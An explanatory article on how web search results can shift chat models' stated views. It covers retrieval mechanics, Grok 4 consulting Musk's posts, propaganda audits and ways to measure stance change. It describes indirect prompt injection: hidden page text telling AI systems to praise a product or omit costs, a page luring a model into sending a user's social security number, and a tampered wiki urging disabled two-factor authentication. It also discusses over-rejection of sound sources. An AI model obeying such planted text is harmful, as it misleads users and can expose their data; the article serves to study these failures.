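# When web search results override a chat model's own view

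## How do web pages get into a chat model's answer, and how can they derail it?

A chat model, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, is a large language model that a company has trained to hold conversations. It writes a reply piece by piece, and each new piece depends on all the text before it. Without search, it relies on its training, which stopped at some date, so companies have added tools that let it look up last night's score or this year's tax thresholds. The same tools can also bring in arguments. A model that has just argued against a policy may read a handful of web pages and come out in favour of it, sometimes because the pages contain good evidence and sometimes only because it read them.

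Engineers call fetching outside text *retrieval*, whether the text comes from the open web or from a store of documents such as a company's files. Using retrieved text to answer a question is called *retrieval-augmented generation*, or RAG. *DRAGged into CONFLICTS* (Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025), a paper on how models handle conflicting sources, counts the search modes of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude as RAG.

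### One search turn

When a user types a question, the application sends it to the model in a list with other messages. According to the October 2025 edition of OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, some of these messages are instructions from OpenAI or an outside developer (OpenAI, 2025). Users usually do not see these instructions, which are commonly called the *system prompt*. One of them lists the tools the model may call and the syntax for calling them.

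The model first has to decide whether to search. According to Anthropic's developer documentation page *Web search tool*, Claude searches when a request depends on news, prices or other facts that may have changed, or when the user asks it to look something up, and it answers directly on established facts and in creative writing. Google's Gemini also judges whether a search would improve its answer. OpenAI makes search optional by default in its newer developer interface, while the search models in its older one always search before they reply. A question such as whether a town should make its buses free falls somewhere between established fact and news, so the same model might answer it from training one day and from the web the next.

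If the model searches, it writes the query itself. In Anthropic's sample exchange about when the mathematician Claude Shannon was born, the query is "claude shannon birth date", and little can go wrong with that. The wording matters more on a contested question. A search for the benefits of free buses will probably return different pages from a search for their failures, so the model's choice of query can bias what it reads.

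The search tool returns a set of results, each with a web address, a title, often a date, and either a short extract (a *snippet*) or a longer stretch of the page. A model given only snippets may treat sources as conflicting when they are not. When Cattan and colleagues ran the query "When did Toyota first come?" through Google Search, the snippets gave 1933, 1937 and 1955, which seem to conflict. The full articles showed that the dates belonged to different events, such as the start of a company division or the release of a first car. OpenAI's reasoning models, which write out working before they answer, can also open a page and search within it.

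Next the application gives the model this material. According to OpenAI, it appends the tool's response to the conversation as a new message and calls the model again, repeating this until the model marks its turn as finished. Anthropic's basic search tool loads every result, and Anthropic says much of this material can be irrelevant. With newer versions, Claude writes and runs code that filters the results before they reach it. The input is large compared with a typed question. The input in Anthropic's Shannon example was 6,039 tokens (a *token* is a word or a piece of one), and OpenAI allows up to 128,000 tokens of context in its web search.

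The model then writes its answer from all of this text and adds citations. OpenAI tells developers that the model often consults more web pages than it cites, so a page can shape an answer without leaving a link for the reader to check.

### One sequence of text

A chat model's *context window* is all the input it has when it writes: the system prompt, the conversation so far, including its own earlier answers, and any pages a search has brought in. OpenAI's developer guide *Conversation state* uses the term for the size of that space, the maximum number of tokens that one request can use, including the reply and any reasoning. The content of the window matters more than its size when a model changes its view.

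The context window holds the user's question, the model's earlier argument and a blog post from the web as a single sequence of tokens. Only role markers and training keep them apart. A role marker labels each message as coming from the system, the developer, the user, the assistant (the model itself) or a tool. The application sets the markers, so a web page's author cannot relabel the page as the user's words. The markers affect the model's behavior only through training. OpenAI trains models on tasks in which instructions conflict and the model must rank them by how much it should trust their source. Text under the tool marker can still influence the reply, and it has to, because the text was fetched to inform the reply.

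The Model Spec ranks instructions by authority. OpenAI's fixed "root" rules come first, followed by system messages, developer messages, user messages and guidelines that users can override. Tool messages have no authority, and the model should ignore instructions inside them unless a higher-ranked source has told it to follow them. OpenAI restated the basic scheme in a March 2026 post.

This ranking governs instructions, and a web page whose author merely asserts that free buses empty the roads contains none. The rule that protects a model from commands in a page therefore does not settle how far the model should believe the page. OpenAI also puts the assistant's own earlier messages in the same bottom rank as tool messages. That makes sense for instructions, since a model should not take orders from itself, but it also means that the ranking gives the model's earlier argument no precedence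 over a page that contradicts it. A model's tendency to hold to a considered view has to come from somewhere else in its training. OpenAI adds that its production models do not yet fully reflect the document.

### What stays for later turns

A page that the model read three questions ago may still be in its context window. According to Anthropic, a developer continuing a Claude conversation that contains search results must send the encrypted results back unchanged, or the request fails. Anthropic's servers decrypt the results and restore the text to Claude's context, where it counts as input tokens again in each later turn.

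Google has built something similar for Gemini. In *Gemini API tooling updates*, Cocirio and Schmid (2026) announced "context circulation", which keeps every built-in tool call and its response in the model's context. Google lists Google Search among the tools that support this feature, which is in preview for Gemini 3 models. The tutorial *Combine Built-in Tools and Function Calling in the Gemini Interactions API* shows that the model can use earlier results to answer a follow-up question without searching again.

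OpenAI's documentation is less direct. Each request to the model is independent, so for the model to appear to remember earlier turns, an application must resend them or have OpenAI store them. Stored conversations hold messages, tool calls and tool outputs. OpenAI also bills all earlier input in a chain of replies as fresh input, and charges for text returned by a search at the model's own rates. These details are consistent with search text staying in the window, but none is an explicit statement that it does.

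These documents are for developers, and the consumer apps may behave differently. When a ChatGPT conversation outgrows the context window, OpenAI shortens it, favouring the newest and most relevant material, and the user may not know. In principle, the model's opening argument could be cut while a page retrieved later remains. Even if the application drops the page, the answer the model wrote from it usually stays in the conversation and is passed back to the model on the next turn as its own earlier reply.

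### Two senses of "injection"

Developers sometimes speak of injecting search results into a prompt, meaning that the application places retrieved text in the context window, as intended. Security researchers use the same word for an attack in which someone plants content in a page so that a model that reads it does what the attacker wants. If the planted content is an instruction, the attack is an *indirect prompt injection*. It is "indirect" because the attacker never talks to the model and relies on the product to put the text in the context window.

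In one example from OpenAI's Model Spec, a user asks about eligibility for a tax credit and mentions their income and social security number. The model searches the web and finds a page that recommends visiting a web address, with both numbers filled in, for "instant qualification verification". If the model visits that address, it sends the user's social security number to a stranger. OpenAI wants the model to keep searching and answer from official sources.

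An attacker can also mislead a model without giving it instructions. In *evidence manipulation*, the attacker publishes misleading pages that look like good evidence, such as a report of an invented trial, which can persuade the model. A milder and much more common practice is *generative engine optimization* (GEO), which means writing web content so that AI search systems retrieve it, cite it or recommend what it advertises. Plenty of GEO is honest marketing. A page can also change a model's answer when there is no attacker, because sincere opinion pieces enter the context window the same way forged evidence does.

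### Four things that can happen after a search

In an invented conversation, a user asks whether their town should make its buses free. The model answers no without searching. It argues that free fares mostly attract people who would otherwise walk or cycle, and that the fare money would do more good if the town spent it on extra buses.

This is the model's *prior answer*, what it says on a question before it sees retrieved text. Here the prior answer is written out. Often the model searches straight away, and the prior answer is then what it *would* have said, which a researcher can find out only by asking the same question with the search tool off. In other cases the model works towards a view in its reasoning before it searches, and the user never sees that view. The model's *stance* is the side it takes, or its degree of agreement, as expressed in its words. Here the model is opposed.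 The word "stance" leaves open whether anything inside the model deserves to be called a belief.

The user now asks the model to check what people have written lately, and it searches.

Suppose the search turns up an evaluation of a two-year trial of free buses in a town of similar size. The evaluators counted passengers and cars before and after, both there and in a neighbouring town that kept its fares. Car traffic fell only where the buses were free, and most of the new passengers had been drivers. The model now supports a trial. It explains that its first objection looks wrong but that its concern about money stands. Intuitively, this change is justified because the evidence bears directly on something the model had argued, though a proper test for a justified change needs more care.

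Suppose instead that the search returns a campaigner's column that praises free buses but gives no figures and leaves out the cost. In its next reply, the model calls free fares a sound policy, although the column doesn't address either of its objections. This is *viewpoint capture*, a change of stance caused by retrieved text but not justified by the quality of the evidence in it. A shift from "opposed" to "undecided" also counts. It is still viewpoint capture even if free buses are an excellent idea, because a column arguing the opposite would have swayed the model just as easily.

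With the same column in its context window, the model might also repeat the column's four points in the same order, with a phrase or two intact and no sign that it weighed them. *Regurgitation* is when a model repeats a page's wording or line of argument instead of giving its own assessment. Copying mechanisms inside the network may contribute to it. Regurgitation can easily accompany capture, but either can occur alone. A model can repeat a page that agrees with its prior answer without changing its stance, and a captured model can defend its new stance in its own words. Repeating the column's points would be appropriate if the user had asked for a summary of it.

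In the last version, the column's web page contains a line of white text on a white background that tells AI systems to recommend free fares and not to mention the cost. The model follows this instruction, so the indirect prompt injection has succeeded. To the user, this reply may look the same as the captured one. An investigator could tell them apart by deleting the hidden line and running the conversation again. The model should still favour free fares if the column itself had swayed it, but not if it had only been following the hidden line. One rerun would not be enough, because chat models usually pick their words with some randomness and can answer the same question differently even when the context is unchanged. Showing that a page *caused* a change takes many runs with the page and many without it.

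Researchers commonly measure attacks by their *attack success rate* (ASR), the share of test cases in which the model says or does what the attacker wanted. If 30 of 100 test conversations end with the model endorsing free buses, the ASR is 30%. When the attacker wants an opinion, the ASR needs a baseline for comparison, because the model might have endorsed free buses in some of those 30 conversations without the attack.

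All four outcomes arise from a *knowledge conflict*, a disagreement between retrieved text and the model's prior answer, or among the retrieved texts themselves. Cattan and colleagues sort the disagreements among texts by how the model should respond. If some sources are out of date, the model should prefer the recent ones. If a source is false or misleading, the model should disregard it. If sources only seem to clash because they answer different versions of the question, the model should combine them without presenting them as a debate. If opinions or research findings really do conflict, the model should describe the dispute neutrally.

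The bus question probably belongs to this last kind. A model that drops its argument against free fares and reports what both camps think is doing what Cattan and colleagues recommend, but its answer no longer includes its own assessment. This is a loss for a user who wanted the model's judgement, though not for one who wanted a survey of the debate. Pages are also not labelled by category, so the model has to work out, partly from the pages themselves, whether it is looking at a falsehood, an old figure or an honest disagreement.

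A model could avoid capture by never changing its view, but that would also be a failure. *Over-rejection* means dismissing sound sources, or refusing to give useful answers, in an effort to resist bad ones. In the bus conversation, a model would be over-rejecting if it read the two-year evaluation, replied that web pages can be unreliable, and repeated its claim that free fares only attract pedestrians and cyclists.

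## Where has this been seen in deployed chatbots?

In July 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released Grok 4, a chat model that can search the web and Musk's social network, X. Within days, users noticed that it sometimes looked up Musk's opinion before giving its own. Here, searching led the model astray without an attacker planting a page for it to find.

### Grok 4 looks up what it thinks

Software developer Simon Willison (2025, *Grok*) reproduced the behavior on his first attempt. He asked the model who it supported in the Israel-Palestine conflict and demanded a one-word answer. The model wrote in its visible reasoning that it had no personal opinions but that a search might help with a controversial topic. It searched the web for Musk's stance on the conflict, then searched X for posts from Musk's account that mentioned Israel, Palestine, Gaza or Hamas. The searches returned 10 web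 pages and 19 posts, and the model answered "Israel".

According to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025), users saw the same kind of search when they asked about abortion, the First Amendment and US immigration. A question about the best type of mango did not trigger one.

Willison doubted that xAI had told the model to consult Musk. Grok 4 would repeat its system prompt when asked, and he found no instruction there to look up Musk's views. xAI had instructed the model to find sources representing all parties on controversial questions that needed a search. His best guess was that the model had learned that xAI built it and that Musk owned xAI, so it searched for Musk's views when someone asked for its opinion.

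xAI gave much the same explanation on 15 July, in a statement that Willison (2025) copied into a separate note. When a user asked "What do you think?", the model reasoned that as an AI it had no opinion. It then searched for what xAI or Musk had said, in order to align itself with the company.

The bias therefore entered when the model wrote its query, before it had read any search results. The wording of the question also mattered. When Willison asked who *one should* support, the model ran three web searches and two searches of X, then produced a table of arguments from both sides instead of the one-word answer he had asked for.

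If Musk's posts changed the answer, this was viewpoint capture, because a company owner's opinion is not evidence about who is right in a war. Willison's test can't show whether they did, because he had no answer from the model with search switched off, and that might have been "Israel" too. He passed on another user's run, in which the model searched for Grok's own earlier statements instead, consulted 40 web pages and answered "Palestine". The answer may have depended on which pages the model read, but two runs could also differ by chance.

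The other fault xAI admitted concerned the model's name. Grok 4 has no surname, so when users asked for one it searched the web and picked up a viral meme in which Grok called itself "MechaHitler". The meme came from Grok's own recent posts on X, in which it had made antisemitic remarks and used that name for itself, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*. xAI blamed those posts on an outdated line in the system prompt that had led Grok to mirror the tone of other people's posts.

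The chatbot's output had become web content, which Grok 4 then read as information about itself. This is closer to regurgitation than to capture, since the model hardly had a view on its surname. Tech Issues Today found that some users got the answer "Hitler", while others got "Smith", "4" or "none".

Nobody seems to have intended either behavior, and xAI changed the system prompt in stages. The Decoder reported that by 13 July the prompt included an instruction not to base preferences on the public statements of Grok's developers. A comment beside it read "a fix to the underlying model is in the works". Two days later xAI announced another line, which required that responses "stem from your independent analysis" and not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or past versions of Grok. If asked for its preferences, the model was to give its own reasoned perspective. This addressed the step xAI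 had identified in the model's reasoning, where it had no opinion and so adopted someone else's.

In a separate addition, xAI told the model that it could not trust third-party sources on the web and X for questions about its own "identity, behavior, or preferences". The company told it to "trust your own knowledge and values" and avoid searching, and later added "even when asked".

This rule applies only to questions about Grok, so it doesn't help a model that reads a one-sided column about free buses. It is also too blunt to make an exception for a user who wants to know what journalists have reported about Grok's behavior. The model must not search for that either, and refusing the request could be over-rejection.

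Outsiders had trouble checking which instructions were in use. Willison noted that xAI updated its public copy of the prompts by hand. He could not find the line that xAI had blamed for the antisemitic posts anywhere in that copy's history.

### Complaints about Bing Chat and ChatGPT

Reports that a search can disrupt a chatbot's behavior predate Grok 4. In February 2023 Microsoft launched Bing Chat, which combined an OpenAI model with Bing's search engine, and users soon shared transcripts in which it turned hostile. One online commenter described it as reasonably polite at first but liable to behave erratically if the user started an argument or if it retrieved something.

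That is an anecdote, and the same discussion gave good reasons for caution. Most people saw only transcripts that others chose to post, often with part of the conversation missing. They did not know the system prompt, and the search results changed over time. Without the retrieved text, a reader can't tell whether Bing Chat followed an instruction in a page, copied the page's tone, or would have turned hostile anyway.

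ChatGPT users complained on OpenAI's community forum after the company added web search. In the thread *Has Anyone Noticed ChatGPT's Search is Getting Worse and Dumber?*, one user asked for information in English only but got mixed languages and what they called "content farm" material. A later contributor assumed that a separate, simpler model took over whenever ChatGPT searched, and complained that it "hijacks the conversation", has no context and can't form a good query. OpenAI's developer documents describe no such handover, but the consumer app may have worked differently.

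Another thread, *Web Search Update Has Compromised ChatGPTs Conversational Depth and Knowledge Retention*, describes a more specific complaint. A user asked for ten years of dividend data for a stock index, and ChatGPT could not find the figures. The user rephrased the question, switched models and finally told ChatGPT to rely on its internal knowledge. It then produced a table that the user judged correct, but when asked again, it replied that it did not know.

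A failed search may have kept the model from giving an answer it could have produced from training. However, the user had changed several things at once, so the cause is unclear, and a table of financial figures produced from memory needs checking. None of these posts describes a change of stance, so they are weak evidence of a related fault and no evidence of viewpoint capture. They also can't show how common the problem was, since satisfied users seldom post about it. The contributor who complained of hijacking wrote that search had only got worse in the months since the thread began.

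### Two journalists' tests

In December 2024 The Guardian tried to mislead ChatGPT's new search tool. According to heise's *Hidden hints on websites can poison ChatGPT Search*, the testers built a page that looked like a product review site and asked ChatGPT about a camera reviewed there. Its answers matched the fake reviews. In further tests, the testers used indirect prompt injection by adding hidden text to the page that asked ChatGPT to rate the product only positively. ChatGPT complied, even though the ratings on the page were negative.

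An attacker could also leave out the request and manipulate the evidence instead. The Star (2025) relayed The Guardian's warning that a large amount of hidden text about a product's benefits might get the product a good assessment despite bad reviews on the same page. The Star also reported that a security researcher had got ChatGPT to return malicious code from websites.

OpenAI did not comment on the specific case, according to Digital Watch's *ChatGPT search found vulnerable to manipulation*. On 23 December 2024, the day before The Guardian published its story, the security company Tenable (2025) asked for a security contact about a related weakness in ChatGPT's search. According to Tenable's advisory, there was still no fix.

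The other test used no hidden text. In early 2026 the BBC reporter Thomas Germain published an article on his personal website titled "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs" and ranked himself first. Newser's *I Fooled AI Into Thinking I'm a Hot Dog Eating Champ* (2026) recounts that he invented a South Dakota championship and filled out the ranking with made-up people and a few real journalists who had agreed to take part. The article took him 20 minutes. Within a day Gemini, ChatGPT and Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries above its search results, were repeating the claim, but Anthropic's Claude was not.

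Germain's test used evidence manipulation and produced regurgitation. Calling the result viewpoint capture would stretch the term, because the chatbots almost certainly had no prior view on which technology reporter eats the most hot dogs. There was also little on the web to contradict him. Google's data show a flat line for searches on the topic, according to Gizmodo's *You Can 'Hack' ChatGPT to Become the World's Best Anything*. The test therefore shows that one page can supply a chatbot's whole answer on a neglected subject, but not that one page can overturn an answer that many good sources support. The controlled attack studies are a better guide to that question.

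An AI search product could still have handled the same page better by telling users that the ranking's only source was the winner's own website. Google did not deal with the claim at first. AI Overviews still repeated it on 24 February, according to The Donut's *It's surprisingly easy to 'hack' the leading AI chatbots* (2026).

### Audits of Russian propaganda

A Moscow-based network of websites called Pravda seems to be trying Germain's trick on an industrial scale. *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (Axios, 2025) reports that NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims in the news, concluded that the network aims more to influence what chatbots say than to persuade readers directly. The network published over 3.6 million articles in 2024. By 2025 it had 370 sites and an output of about six million articles, according to figures from NewsGuard's Chine Labbé in Pplware's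 *Desinformação pró-Rússia "engana" chatbots de IA*.

Such pages could affect a model's answer through its training data or through a live search, and counting false answers does not show which of the two caused them.

NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on false claims from a Russian fake news network and published the results in March 2025. The chatbots repeated the claims in 33.5% of cases, debunked them in 48.2% and gave inconclusive answers in 18.2%, according to The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots*.

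A peer-reviewed study, *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found much lower figures a month later. On 22 April 2025 the researchers put 13 questions to the ordinary web versions of ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Copilot and Grok-2. They ran four separate instances of each chatbot in Manchester and four in Bern, which gave 416 answers. Only 21 of these, or 5%, supported the false claim. Thirty-four answers, or 8%, linked to a Pravda site, and four of those used the link to support disinformation.

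The researchers criticised NewsGuard for withholding its full list of questions, for using obscure ones designed to evade safety filters, and for counting answers as failures even when they had flagged a claim as disinformation. They proposed that the failures came instead from *data voids*, topics that reliable sources barely cover, so that a search turns up whatever else exists. If the Pravda network had broadly influenced the models, its links should have appeared for many kinds of questions, but they appeared almost entirely for narrow ones that closely matched its stories, such as claims about biological laboratories in Ukraine and Armenia.

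This comparison is weak on one side, because only three of the 13 questions concerned widely debunked claims. The two explanations are also compatible. A propagandist can both create and fill a void by inventing an event that no reputable outlet has covered, a possibility the researchers acknowledge. Their evidence counts against the idea that volume alone changes a chatbot's answers on every subject, but it is consistent with manipulation on obscure ones.

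NewsGuard found a higher rate in January 2026, when it tested five claims from the Pravda network and chatbots repeated them as true in half of cases, according to Pplware. Some products had improved since 2025, while others still cited Pravda sites. With only five claims, the choice of claims could account for much of the rise. In NewsGuard's broader audits, which cover false news of all kinds, the rate fell from 35% in August 2025 (*AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year*, 2025) to just over 28% in January 2026 (*Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor*, 2026).

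A chatbot's answer can also depend on the language of the question. Journalists at France 24 asked Microsoft's Copilot about a false story that a Dane had died in an attack on a flying school in the Ukrainian city of Kryvyi Rih. Copilot rejected the story in English and French but confirmed it in Finnish, Danish and Slovenian. This is consistent with data voids, since fact-checkers may have addressed a claim in English but not in Finnish.

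Chatbots can still cite the Pravda network only rarely. The German broadcaster NDR put 30 queries to chatbots in 2026 and found Pravda among the sources for only two, according to Centrum.cz's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty. Jak kremelská propaganda infikuje AI*. However, a chatbot can repeat one of the network's stories from another page without citing Pravda.

The think tank Demos studied a different operation, the Foundation to Battle Injustice, which is under sanctions and has ties to the late Yevgeny Prigozhin. The study's co-author Carl Miller (2026) reports in *AI Manipulation* that 16.6% of 3,000 answers from five models served the operation's aim, and another 30.9% discussed its claims without flagging the source as illegitimate. InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026) reports that the models rebutted the claims in 52% of answers.

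Demos believes the operation's websites were designed deliberately, partly because 98% of the pages it audited let AI crawlers extract text without limit. flyingpenguin's *Haversack of RAG*, a hostile review, objects that the researchers asked leading questions and had no proof that Russia built the sites to fool AI models. The objection about intent has some merit, because plenty of ordinary websites are just as open to crawlers. Neither Mistral nor OpenAI described a specific change in response to the findings. Mistral told reporters that it keeps improving its detection of disinformation, and OpenAI pointed to its filtering and its work on exposing covert influence campaigns.

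The most recent audit is the Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (October 2026). Its researchers deliberately built their questions from data voids where Kremlin-aligned sites were active. Claude Sonnet 5 repeated a contested or false claim in 70% of 128 answers and Mistral Large in 71%.

Those figures include answers that repeated a claim in order to question it. Mistral presented the claim as true in 48% of the answers that repeated it, and Claude in 28%, or roughly a third of all Mistral's answers and a fifth of Claude's. The researchers picked topics on which they expected trouble, so neither share is a reliable guide to ordinary use.

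One question was whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, which it had not. Claude attributed the claim to Russia's Ministry of Defense and said it could find no independent confirmation, which was a fair account of thin evidence. The researchers asked Mistral eight times and got a different answer each time, ranging from "no evidence" to repeating the claim as fact. Neither model is likely to have had a prior view on Volnoye for a web page to change, and the same is probably true for many of the obscure claims in these audits.

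GDI also gave Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude from its searches. Those sites appeared in the search results for 30 of 34 matched answers without the list, and for only one with it. Claude agreed with the false claim about as often in both conditions (10 and 13 answers). Other pages may well have carried the same claims, though the sample is too small to rule out a benefit from the list.

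## When is a change of view after a search a mistake?

In most of the propaganda audits, the chatbots had no earlier view to give up, so a false answer was simply an error. It is harder to judge a model that had a view and dropped it after a search. Search would be useless if a model never changed its view, but a model that adopted the view of whatever it read last would be no better. To call a change a mistake, an investigator needs some idea of how much the pages *should* have changed the model's view.

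### Three pages against a claim

For a simple factual claim, probability theory gives an answer. Suppose a model thinks a claim is 80% likely to be true, which is the same as odds of 4 to 1 in its favour. It searches and finds three pages that contradict the claim, each of them three times likelier to turn up if the claim is false than if it is true. If the pages are independent, Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on evidence, divides the odds by three for each page:

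$$\frac{4}{1} \times \frac{1}{3} \times \frac{1}{3} \times \frac{1}{3} = \frac{4}{27}$$

Odds of 4 to 27 are a probability of 4/31, or about 13%. The model should now say that the claim is probably false.

But suppose all three pages copied the same press release. The extra copies add no evidence, so the model should divide its odds by three only once. That gives odds of 4 to 3, or about 57%, so the model should be much less confident than before but still lean towards its first answer. Calling the claim false would count one source three times, while staying at 80% would be over-rejection, because it ignores the evidence from that source.

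Usually the model can't tell whether the pages share a source. Suppose it thinks copying and independence are equally likely, and that any one source would contradict the claim 60% of the time if it were false and 20% of the time if it were true. Three independent pages would then all contradict a false claim 21.6% of the time and a true one 0.8% of the time. Three copies would do so 60% and 20% of the time. Averaging the two possibilities gives 40.8% and 10.4%, a ratio of just under 4, so the model's belief should fall from 80% to about 50%. That is much closer to the 57% it should hold if the pages were copies than to the 13% it should hold if they were independent, because copies agree far more often and the agreement is therefore some evidence that the pages share a source.

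The strength of the evidence also depends on how a page reached the model. A campaigner for free buses will write in favour of them whether or not they work, so the column's existence is hardly evidence, although any figures in it might be. The same goes for critical pages the model found by searching for "free bus failures". If a page was already in the model's training data, the 80% may already reflect it, in which case reading it again should change little.

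The example shows only the direction and rough size of a reasonable change, because nobody can assign an exact ratio to a blog post and a chat model may not have anything as stable as an 80% belief.

*BeliefShift* (Myakala, Agrawal and Manche, 2026) makes a similar distinction for people who talk to chatbots. It calls a user's change of belief *revision* when new evidence causes it, and *drift* when the model merely keeps nudging the user. The two can look alike in a transcript, so the annotators worked with a log of the new facts introduced in each session. An investigator could do the same for a model that reads web pages, by listing what each page adds to what the model had already considered and then asking whether those additions support the change.

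### The standard depends on the question

Cattan and colleagues built a test based on their types of conflict. They collected 458 queries and ran most of them through Google Search. Each query had 9.2 results on average. Two annotators independently labeled the results of each query, and a third reviewed the labels.

| Type of conflict | Example query | Expected response | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|
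| No conflict | When did the Titanic set sail? | Answer directly, without adding doubt | 161 |
| Complementary information | Is public transportation faster than driving in cities? | Combine the partial answers, without staging a debate | 115 |
| Conflicting opinions or research | Is fasting beneficial for individuals with diabetes? | Summarise each side neutrally | 115 |
| Outdated information | How many countries have recognized same-sex marriage? | Prefer the newest figure; mentioning older ones is optional | 62 |
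| Misinformation | When did season 5 of *Prison Break* come out? | Disregard the wrong source | 5 |

Models often included the correct answer but didn't respond in the expected way. With an ordinary prompt, the share of responses that matched the expected behavior ranged from 59.4% (Gemma 3 27B) to 68.3% (Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning on). Yet on questions with a single correct answer, 87% to 92% of responses contained it. For example, one response gave the correct premiere date for *Prison Break* and then added the wrong date as if both were true.

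Conflicting opinions caused the most trouble. Gemini 2.5 Flash, again with reasoning on, handled only 36.2% of those queries as expected. In a sample of its failures, Cattan and colleagues found that it had presented a single viewpoint, or several with a strong bias towards one. They then had the model name the type of conflict in a separate step before answering, and the figure rose to 73.3%.

Across all models and question types, this two-step method raised the share of expected responses by 9 percentage points on average. Doing both steps in one prompt raised it by 5.5 points, and telling the model the true type raised it by 24. Models named the right type only 53% to 65% of the time, which probably explains part of the gap. On queries with no conflict, however, Gemini's score fell from 78.4% to 74.7% with two steps and to 71.0% with one. A model that has just read a list of possible conflicts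 may hedge about things nobody disputes.

These results come from models of 2024 and 2025. Gemini 2.5 Flash graded the responses, including its own, and its grades matched human judgement on 89% of a sample of 100. The test included only five cases of misinformation, too few to show much about how models handle false pages. It also measured how models handle disagreement among sources, without comparing those sources with the model's prior answer. The 73.3% therefore shows that Gemini could describe a dispute well when prompted to, but not that it could keep a sound view of its own.

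The types are still useful for deciding when a model *should* give up its prior answer. If the answer is an outdated fact, the model should need little evidence. In one example, sources put the number of visitors to the International Space Station at 244 as of September 2021, 258 as of May 2022 and 279 as of March 2024. All three figures could have been correct when written. A model whose training stopped in 2022 should give up its own figure if it finds one reliable newer page, even if many older pages agree with the model.

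Disputed facts need more care, because recency matters less and the quality and independence of the sources matter more. If ten news articles report the same small study of fasting, a model should treat them as one small study. A large trial that contradicts the model's answer could reasonably change that answer, while a second small study should perhaps only make the model less certain.

Bayes' rule can't settle a question of value, such as whether a town should care more about cheap travel than about frequent buses, because the answer doesn't make any page more or less likely to exist. But most policy questions also have a factual part. A good trial can change the model's estimate of how many drivers would switch to the bus, and this may be enough to change its recommendation. The model should change the weight it gives to cheap travel only if a page contains a reason it had not considered.

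When a question is about the model itself, whether changing its view after a search is a mistake depends on what the user wants to know. A model's training stops before its release, so a news report may be a better source than its own memory for its price or its public failures. But a user who asks "What do you think?" wants the model's own assessment, which no outside page can supply. Grok 4 was therefore wrong to look up Musk's posts to answer such a question, whatever the posts contained.

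### What OpenAI asks of its models

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) generally gives tool messages no authority. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the October 2025 edition clarified that models may sometimes treat relevant tool output as having implicit authority, if this fits what the user wants and avoids unintended side effects.

In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks the model to follow the security instructions on their company's internal wiki. An attacker has altered the page to include directions to turn off two-factor authentication and give outside accounts administrative access. OpenAI wants the model to point out that these steps contradict normal security practice and to ask the user for confirmation. The user's request gave the page some authority, but the model still has to judge its contents.

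OpenAI also tells the model not to let lower-ranked text affect how it interprets higher-ranked principles, whether the text contains an order, a moral appeal or a logical argument. This protects OpenAI's rules. A good argument on a web page should still be able to change the model's view on bus fares.

In February 2025, OpenAI said that its models should not steer users towards an agenda and should be objective by default. In the October 2025 edition, OpenAI explains why it sets defaults with an example from politics, where a model has to reconcile a neutral stance with helping the user explore ideas freely. OpenAI prefers to handle such cases with guidelines that the context can override. For instance, a request for a one-sided debate speech gives the model a reason to argue for one side.

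OpenAI lists later updates to the document in December 2025 and on 18 August 2026. The August update clarifies how models should handle false or unsupported premises. OpenAI mentions no change to the authority of tool results in its summary of either update.

The preference for neutrality makes viewpoint capture harder to detect. If a model argues against free buses, searches, and then describes both sides without choosing, the pages may have weakened its view, which would count as capture. But the model may instead have defaulted to neutrality because the results made the question look more controversial, and that would not be capture.

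### Four ways to measure a change

The simplest measure is the *flip rate*. A researcher has the model choose a side before and after it reads, then counts how often the side changes:

$$\text{flip rate} = \frac{\text{number of questions on which the model changed sides}}{\text{number of questions asked}}$$

If the model changes sides on 12 of 100 questions, its flip rate is 12%. This measure is easy to understand, but it counts a small move across 50% as a full change and excludes a large loss of confidence that stops short of 50%. In the Bayesian example, a justified fall from 80% to 57% would not count as a flip.

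A numerical scale can catch such changes. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, asked models to rate their agreement from 0 (complete agreement with the opposing statement) to 100 (complete agreement with the supporting one), with 50 as neutral. Simply averaging the changes would hide a lot of movement, since a rise on one question would cancel a fall on another. So they gave each change a sign that depends on the model's starting side:

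$$\text{shift} = s \times (\text{rating after} - \text{rating before})$$

Here *s* is +1 if the model started below 50 and −1 if it started above, so a positive shift means that the model moved toward the opposite side. A move from 30 to 55 is a change of +25 and a shift of +25. A move from 70 to 60 is a change of −10 but a shift of +10, because *s* is −1. The average shift for these two models is +17.5, and their flip rate is 50%, because only the first crossed 50. A model that went from 70 to 85 would have a shift of −15, because it moved further toward its original side.

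The formula has two weaknesses. If a model starts at exactly 50, it has no side to move away from, so *s* is undefined. Random variation can also look like a real shift. For example, suppose a model answers 40 or 60 with equal probability each time, whatever it has read. Half the time, it gives the same rating before and after the search, for a shift of 0. The other half, it moves 20 points away from its starting side, for a shift of +20. Its average shift is therefore +10, even though the pages had no effect.

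One remedy is to set the sign by the *page's* side instead, so that movement towards the page counts as positive wherever the model started. The random model's shifts then average zero, provided that the researcher assigns pages by chance rather than picking each one to oppose the model's first rating.

A model that changes its stated view may not change how it acts. Geng and colleagues therefore also gave models tasks in which a choice implies a stance. For example, picking a vegan restaurant implies support for veganism, which another question asks about directly. In some tasks the model chose among invented software tools, and another model, GPT-5-mini, classified the position that the choice reflected. For the bus question, a researcher could ask the model to divide a transport budget between free fares and extra services. Stated views and actions often shift by different amounts, so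 a study that measures only one of them can mislead.

*Text overlap* is the amount of wording that an answer shares with the page, and it measures regurgitation. Regurgitation and capture can each occur without the other, so a researcher needs to measure both text overlap and stance.

### A test with proper controls

Geng and colleagues, in the reading and research part of their study, asked models 51 survey questions on political issues such as gun control and abortion. The models then read or researched material on 14 topics, half conservative-leaning and half progressive-leaning, and answered the questions again. This kind of before-and-after comparison is the core of any test of viewpoint capture, but a researcher needs to run several versions of it to find out what caused a change.

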